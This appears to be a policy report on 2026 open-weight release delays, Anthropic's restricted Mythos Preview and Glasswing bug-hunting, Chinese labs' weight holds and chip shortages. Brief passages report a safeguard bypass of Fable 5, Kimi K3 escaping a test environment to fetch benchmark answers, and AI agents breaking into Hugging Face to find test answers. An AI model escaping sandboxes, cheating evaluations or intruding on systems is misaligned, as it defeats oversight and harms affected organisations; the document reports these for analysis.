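Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it introduced the model, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Wang described 1.3 as competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model at the time. If he was right, Meta had a lead with 1.3, unlike with 1.2, that a delay could protect. That lead had probably ended by 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same as Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index.

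Meta may also have given away part of 1.3 by releasing the weights of 1.2. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so withholding 1.3 protects only what that training added. A well-equipped laboratory could try to reproduce the later training from the published weights, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch.

European law gives Meta little extra reason to publish weights. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. According to The Next Web, frontier models will generally be that powerful. The exemption also requires a licence without commercial restrictions, and the licence for Muse Spark Open has some.

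### Safety, commerce and what would have happened anyway

The release dates show what people could download on a given day, but they are less useful for working out what rivals would have done if the Western companies had been quicker. Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 before the July date for gpt-oss and published Kimi K3 before Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2, so it can't have been reacting to either release. This suggests that Moonshot keeps its own schedule, but it had known about OpenAI's plans since March 2025 and might have hurried to publish first.

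It is even harder to know whether a delay prevented any harm. None of the three companies has pointed to an attack that would have happened if it had published sooner, but that doesn't prove the delays were useless, since an attack that never took place leaves no trace. Equally good open models are better evidence that the delays did little, because most attackers could use those models instead of waiting.

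What each company waited for gives some evidence of its motives. OpenAI tied its July postponement to safety tests and published the results, including some unflattering ones. Nothing in the record shows that it also wanted to improve the model after seeing Kimi K2, though it may have. xAI tied its releases to the arrival of a successor, as a company would if it wanted to protect sales. Musk's rule would have the same effect whether the old model was harmless or dangerous.

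Meta's timing fits both explanations, since it finished its safety training and introduced a better closed model before it published the weights. Its decision on Muse Spark 1.3 could help distinguish them. If Meta publishes the weights soon after replacing the model, without new safety work, its approach will look much like xAI's. If it keeps them closed because of a particular test result and publishes that result, outsiders could check whether an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do the same thing.

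## What defenders gained from the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. This restricted release is the best example so far of how defenders use the extra time when a leading developer holds a model back.

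Anthropic restricted access to a closed model rather than delaying the publication of its weights. The case can still show how long a leader stays ahead of open models in a dangerous skill, and how much defenders can fix in that time. It is less useful for judging what happens when a release delay ends, because Anthropic kept control of the model. Anthropic also let defenders use the model during the restriction, so they gained a better tool as well as time. A developer that withholds its weights without granting such access gives defenders only the time.

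### From restricted access to general release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to search their own software for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have used the flaw to crash it.

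On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later it released a slightly stronger model in two versions, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain risky requests, such as some about hacking or biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public had waited 63 days for a model of this class and still couldn't use its full hacking capabilities.

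On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

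Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reports that many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so it had an interest in this result. But if it is right, the bypass added almost no risk.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, the newest model, on 26 June after two weeks without it, and others waited longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that a government without a settled process for such cases is likely to overreact this way again.

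### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos finds flaws in software and how well it turns known flaws into working attacks, which is called exploit development.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of that trend. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

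Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations added to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better the model was than older ones at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

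In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because the group found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better, which saves human reviewers time.

The restriction therefore limited people's ability to develop exploits more clearly than their ability to find flaws. That favours withholding, because attackers need working exploits, while defenders can do much of their work with models already on sale. Defenders used Anthropic's code-scanning product, which is based on the generally available Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch.

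### When open models caught up

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's on 28 August. Neither model clearly matched Mythos Preview.

| Open model | Weights published | Days after 7 April | Comparison with the Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 111 | Completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, against six for Mythos Preview; built no attacks of the most serious kind on ExploitBench |
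| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 143 | Five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 | About level with Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks |

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks, because Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. One gap in this evidence is that AISI tested Kimi on different networks, not on "Cooling Tower", a second AISI network that Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts when every other model had failed.

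Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at developing exploits remains uncertain because no good public test has measured it. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. By December 2026, an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview in one important skill, but no public test had established that any open model matched it in all of them.

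A developer with a model like Mythos Preview could therefore have delayed public access to its network-attack skills by up to 211 days (about seven months). The delay would be shorter if GLM-5.3 was already good enough, and longer for any skill that open models still lacked. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released five months later.

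The lead over other closed models was much shorter. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete "The Last Ones" with their outer safeguards switched off. An attacker who could trick one of those models into helping didn't have to wait for open weights. Defenders' models kept improving too. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another upgrade within a week of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

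### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies that searched their own software made quick progress. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.

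These results come from Anthropic and companies that work with it, and nobody has published the total number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners fixed. Palo Alto Networks had a false alarm rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company adapted the model to its own systems.

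Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, has been much harder to fix. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects. Security firms check many of the possible flaws before Anthropic reports them to each project's maintainers, who then have to write a fix. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but such averages normally leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

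The backlog grew from there. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings, which at the beginning of November gave these totals:

- 37,966 possible flaws found by its models
- 6,376 checked by outside security firms, which confirmed 94.2% of them
- 5,087 reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly and possibly containing false alarms
- 629 patched by the maintainers

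Almost seven months after the announcement, about 87% of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Of those that had, only 12% had a known fix.

Critics have used an even lower number. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, had noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he suspected that Anthropic hadn't reviewed its records carefully. VulnCheck itself had found 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, so the ledger is probably incomplete. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who hadn't yet heard about most of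 the findings.

Many of the unfixed flaws may not matter much. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic in November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Security researchers had already examined curl more thoroughly than most projects, so others may have more serious flaws left to find.

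VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the low number doesn't show whether defenders needed the head start. People may have installed the fixes in time, or attackers may not yet have had a tool good enough to exploit the flaws.

### Whether fixes arrived before the open models

Mozilla's 271 fixes almost certainly reached most Firefox users before anyone could download Kimi K3. They were in Firefox more than two months earlier, and the browser normally updates itself.

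For open-source projects, the table sets the number of known fixes beside the arrival of open models.

| Date | Possible flaws found | Known fixes | Open models available by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) | neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.3 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | Kimi K3.1 Pro followed two days later |

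Most of the known backlog of reports was still unfixed when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable open model, came out. Maintainers had about 4,450 reports without a known fix. At the rate since September, roughly 26 fixes a week, clearing them would take more than three years. It should take less time than that, because many reports were recent, some describe nothing dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't learn of some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

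A fix also protects nobody until people install it. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to Moody's figures reported by Poireault's magazine in October. If those three months start when a fix becomes available, a flaw that takes two weeks to fix would stay open for about 105 days after it is reported. A flaw reported on 7 April would have stayed open until just before Kimi K3's weights came out. One reported on 22 May would have stayed open until early September, after GLM-5.3 but well before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

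Publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it, because it shows them where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks demonstrated. Installing fixes faster would reduce this risk no matter how long developers hold back their models.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for defenders. That seems right for a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and can send updates directly to users, but it is too optimistic for volunteer projects and the organisations that depend on them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, like Toner, expect preparations against biological threats to take even longer.

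More delay alone would have done little for flaws that were still waiting for review. Anthropic similarly said in May that people's capacity to check and fix flaws had become the main limit. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. VulnCheck objects that this gives more work to the volunteers the project had promised to help.

### Defenders without access

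Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to the restricted release by June, but wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that powerful models, especially open ones, should go to "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)", as Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported.

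His company, Hugging Face, had just needed one. In July, AI agents broke in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and were looking for answers to tests OpenAI was giving them.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and work out what had happened. The team first sent the material to leading models through their developers' services, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

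The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the team reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Running it privately also meant the team didn't have to send the credentials outside the company.

This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence against withholding Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the log despite being well behind that model at hacking. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model, which many small companies don't. It wrote that the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a private model ready before an attack.

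Vetted access could solve part of the problem without open weights. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels, with fewer blocked requests for people who qualify. That would help a company that had applied beforehand, but not one that first realised it needed access during an attack.

Papadatos replied to Delangue that hospitals adapt more slowly than attackers, The Next Web reported, and the same is true of small organisations. A small clinic could download a powerful model and still have nobody to run it. It would gain more if the companies that make its software found the flaws first and sent out fixes. Project Glasswing can therefore protect people outside the programme if they install the updates for software that its partners repair. It does much less for a firm that writes its own software or has a badly configured network. An open model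 could help that firm if it had someone skilled enough to use it, but the model would also be available to attackers.

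## Chinese developers that held weights back: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two leading Chinese developers delayed publishing model weights in the second half of 2026, although the case against delay usually assumes that Chinese rivals publish weights as soon as a model is ready. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days and to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing their weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for 14 days. Only Z.ai is known to have waited for safety reasons.

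| Model | First offered | Weights published | Release lag | Reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days | none known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | safety tests and stronger safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26 August (earlier under a code name) | 26 August | none after the official launch | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days | none known |

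These short lags add noticeably to the leads of closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model at its level on Raschka's index. If Moonshot had published them on the day it began selling access, the lead would have been 52 days.

### Moonshot's two waits

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the date it had promised. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company released a technical report and three of its training tools at the same time. Preparing these may account for some of the 11-day delay. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to wait, since no other company could sell access to the model until the weights were out.

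The licence protects some of that income. Anyone may use, modify and share Kimi K3, and companies that use it only internally face no extra conditions, according to TechInformed. But a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. Willison (2026) found seven hosting companies offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter when the weights came out, mostly at Moonshot's own price.

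The wait also gave UK AISI and CAISI time to publish their test results before the release. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot published the weights four days later as planned. In August, when Moonshot could no longer withdraw the weights, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reported.

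With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot did more to reduce the risk, but before the 12-day wait began. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

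Moonshot then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run its own code on the target. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, to 81%. Moonshot had this result by launch day, so it didn't need the 12 days to remove the data.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). It also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's December tests support this claim for attacks on networks, where Kimi performed about as well as a model from June.

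However, Moonshot's rule compares open weights with closed models, whose full hacking skills the public can't use. A criminal whom Anthropic would block can run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately. An open model could therefore meet the rule and still give attackers something new. A stronger argument that the release added little is that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at this kind of attack.

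### GLM-5.3 and Z.ai's warning

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners would get the model's more sensitive hacking functions, in controlled environments. Ordinary customers could already pay to use the model for programming.

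The table shows Z.ai's own results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in source code | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

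GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. It beat Mythos 5 by about eleven of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once, so chance could easily explain the lead. On the two tests of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored far below the American models but well above Kimi K3. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match those UK AISI and CAISI published in July. Z.ai may have copied those scores and run only GLM-5.3 itself, in which case differences in setup could have affected the comparison.

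In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting those flaws.

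Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all the improvement came from later training. Withholding the weights therefore protected only what that training added, as with Muse Spark 1.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro is similar because Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further. Someone could also train the published model on the kind of hacking exercises that Moonshot had removed, although nobody appears to have measured how much that would cost.

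Even so, Z.ai held back a capability that people couldn't yet get from another downloadable model, unlike Meta with Muse Spark 1.2 or xAI with Grok 2.5. No open model in Z.ai's comparison came close to GLM-5.3 at building attacks, so by the earlier formula, the hold probably delayed public access to that level of skill by the full 14 days.

### What the two weeks changed

There is no public evidence that Z.ai changed the model during the hold. Its model card repeats the hacking scores from launch day and describes no new safeguards. Z.ai may have trained the model to refuse more requests and not rerun the tests, but users can remove trained refusals from open weights. If Z.ai had made the model worse at hacking, it would have had good reason to publish the lower scores.

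The delay may have been more useful to defenders. On launch day, Z.ai opened a website listing software flaws that its GLM models had found. The company claimed more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Two weeks was still very little time. At the average pace Anthropic reported for Project Glasswing, a maintainer who learned of a serious flaw on 14 August would have finished the fix around the time Z.ai published the weights, and most users would have installed the fix after that.

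Z.ai also weakened its precaution by releasing GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, two days before the hold ended. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, and Z.ai published the weights on the day it revealed what the model was. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, estimates that a model of this kind runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, so many more people can run it than the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Releasing Flash early did little harm if it is much worse at hacking than the full model, but if it is nearly as good, Z.ai delayed the model that fewer attackers could run. Z.ai's model card for the larger model gives no scores for Flash.

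### Brockman's warning and the replies

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by linking to Z.ai's announcement and warning that open models with hacking skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could still be right about what attackers could do with such a model, even though OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

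Z.ai responded to this kind of concern by arguing that defenders need open models too. It wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield", but admitted that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the OpenAI break-in supports the argument that defenders need open models. But GLM-5.2 is much worse than GLM-5.3 at building attacks, so the investigation doesn't show that defenders needed GLM-5.3's extra skill within two weeks.

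DeepLearning.AI's article, which welcomes the release, suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants. It notes that Kimi K3 built no attacks of the most serious kind in the official tests. That result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on the same benchmark and later produced working attacks on Firefox.

A more sceptical view is that the hold was good for business. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls cybersecurity a new selling point for the company. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to publish right away also advertises its capabilities, and Z.ai had no competition from other hosts for two weeks. Z.ai may also have hoped to reassure the US government, which was considering how to regulate open models.

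Moonshot waited almost as long before releasing the weights of both Kimi models and gave no safety reason, so Z.ai might well have waited about two weeks for commercial reasons alone. But Z.ai also limited the hacking functions to selected partners, which a company interested only in early sales would have had less reason to do. Z.ai could have had both commercial and safety motives, and a two-week hold is too short to tell them apart.

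### Why Chinese companies publish their best models

Chinese developers started at a disadvantage. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes two shocks in late 2022: American export controls on advanced chips, then ChatGPT. Publishing weights helps a trailing company find users abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* credits downloadable weights with driving adoption of Chinese models outside China.

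Open weights probably also help with two problems that are harder to solve by lowering prices. A foreign bank may refuse to send its records to a company in Beijing but be willing to run Kimi on its own machines. A developer with too few chips to serve customers worldwide can let foreign hosts serve them on their own hardware. Moonshot's licence gives it a chance to earn money from the largest of those hosts.

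The Chinese government also encourages openness. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reports that the government promotes open models as an alternative to closed American ones, and that Xi Jinping has presented access to Chinese AI as part of what China offers developing economies. Beijing's municipal government promoted Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* before the model's weights were released.

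Despite these reasons to publish, some companies keep some of their models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Alibaba offered a preview of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to open its weights later, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so it can gain from Moonshot's openness while keeping some of its own models closed. As a Chinese company's models improve, it has more to earn by selling access and less need to attract attention by giving them away.

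### Beijing's new export rules

The Chinese government has started to review some releases. In July, officials and AI companies discussed licences or export limits for advanced models, possibly covering both closed models and open weights, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad that day, before the rules were final. Public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

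Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites without any export procedure, but sending the underlying technology abroad, including weights, could require a licence. On its own, this would push companies towards closed models. To avoid that, the ministry proposed simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, describes these licences as automatic, so that companies could export almost as soon as they reported. It says that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then published models. It also gives examples of the draft's technical thresholds, such as more than two trillion parameters, more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi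 K3.1 Pro exceeds the first, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It isn't clear whether Moonshot had to register it, but the company published the weights on time.

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that openness helps safety, because testing a model costs far less than training one and many more researchers can look for dangers if they have the weights. But a problem that outsiders find after publication is in every copy already downloaded. Outside researchers could do much of the testing during a release lag if the developer gave them access.

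For now, the rules look more like a way to monitor open releases than to stop them, but officials could tighten them without a new law by refusing licences or approving them more slowly. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. If officials classed a model like GLM-5.3 as such a tool, they could impose a much longer delay than Z.ai chose. The government might do this to keep a strategic advantage, but foreign defenders would get the same extra time.

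### A token delay or a shared practice

Two weeks is enough for outside experts to run some tests and for companies such as Mozilla to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is far too short for most of the work that Project Glasswing showed to be necessary. Z.ai's hold also looks like a token gesture because its length was apparently fixed. If a developer plans to publish after two weeks whatever its tests find, the delay has some value as notice, but the developer isn't using the tests to decide whether the release is safe.

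Moonshot didn't copy the hold with its next model, so waiting for safety reasons isn't yet common practice. But both companies measured how well their models could attack software, published the results before the weights, and accepted that these skills were a reason for caution. Rivals and governments could build on these steps if they try to agree on longer delays that bind several developers.

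Moonshot's rule could eventually matter more than Z.ai's two-week delay. If the leading Chinese developers all kept their open models at least three months behind public closed models in hacking ability, a Western developer at the frontier could count on roughly that much lead. At present, Moonshot judges its own compliance using a private test. Nobody will know how firm the commitment is until a model fails that test and Moonshot has to either break its rule or miss a release date.

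## Forecasts of how Chinese chip shortages will affect the gap

Chinese companies publish the best open models, so the further they fall behind, the more a Western leader gains from a delay. For example, if a Chinese chip shortage widened the leader's advantage over open rivals to eight months, a 180-day delay would postpone public access to similar capabilities by the full 180 days. If the lead disappeared, the delay would not postpone access at all.

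A chip shortage in China can lengthen closed models' lead over open ones by only a limited amount, because American companies with plenty of chips also publish weights. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index when Amazon released its weights. Even if Chinese companies had published nothing, the first closed model at Ergo's level would have led open models by about six months.

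### Why fewer chips could widen the gap

A developer with few chips has to train smaller models or train them for less time. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the computing used for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A company whose supply grows more slowly than that falls further behind the largest runs every year. It can also run fewer of the small-model experiments that researchers usually use to test many ideas before they commit to a large model.

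AI companies need chips both to serve users and to train new models. A company that is short of chips has to choose between the two, and turning users away leaves it with less money to buy more chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Chinese developers complain about the shortage. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in its technical paper on DeepSeek V3.2. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. A company seeking investment or government help has reasons to stress what it lacks, but Tang was also playing down the success of Chinese open models,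 including his own company's.

Closed labs may also extend their lead by using unreleased models in their own research. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs get similar help somewhat later. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which saves time and money on experiments. But a model that suggests more experiments is less useful to a lab without the chips to run them, so AI help with research probably favours American companies even when Chinese models are equally good.

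### How large the shortage is

Researchers often measure computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022 that would give the same processing power. Estimates of China's share of the world total range from about 5% to 16%, mainly because they count different things:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips that mainland customers bought.
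- About 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Epoch AI based this estimate on customs records.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, and arrives at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 16% of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

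Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

China can't soon make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

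The shortage is less severe for serving users than for training. How quickly a chip can generate answers depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory, and by that measure Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI also describes an optimistic case in which Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still far less than Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

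Unlike forecasts that expect China's share of computing to shrink, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that it will rise from around 11% to 15% by 2031. However, it measures computing by electricity use, which overstates China's share if its chips do less work per watt.

### Chip sales and rentals in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a slightly older chip, case by case under the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent but made each company keep most of its allowance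 outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

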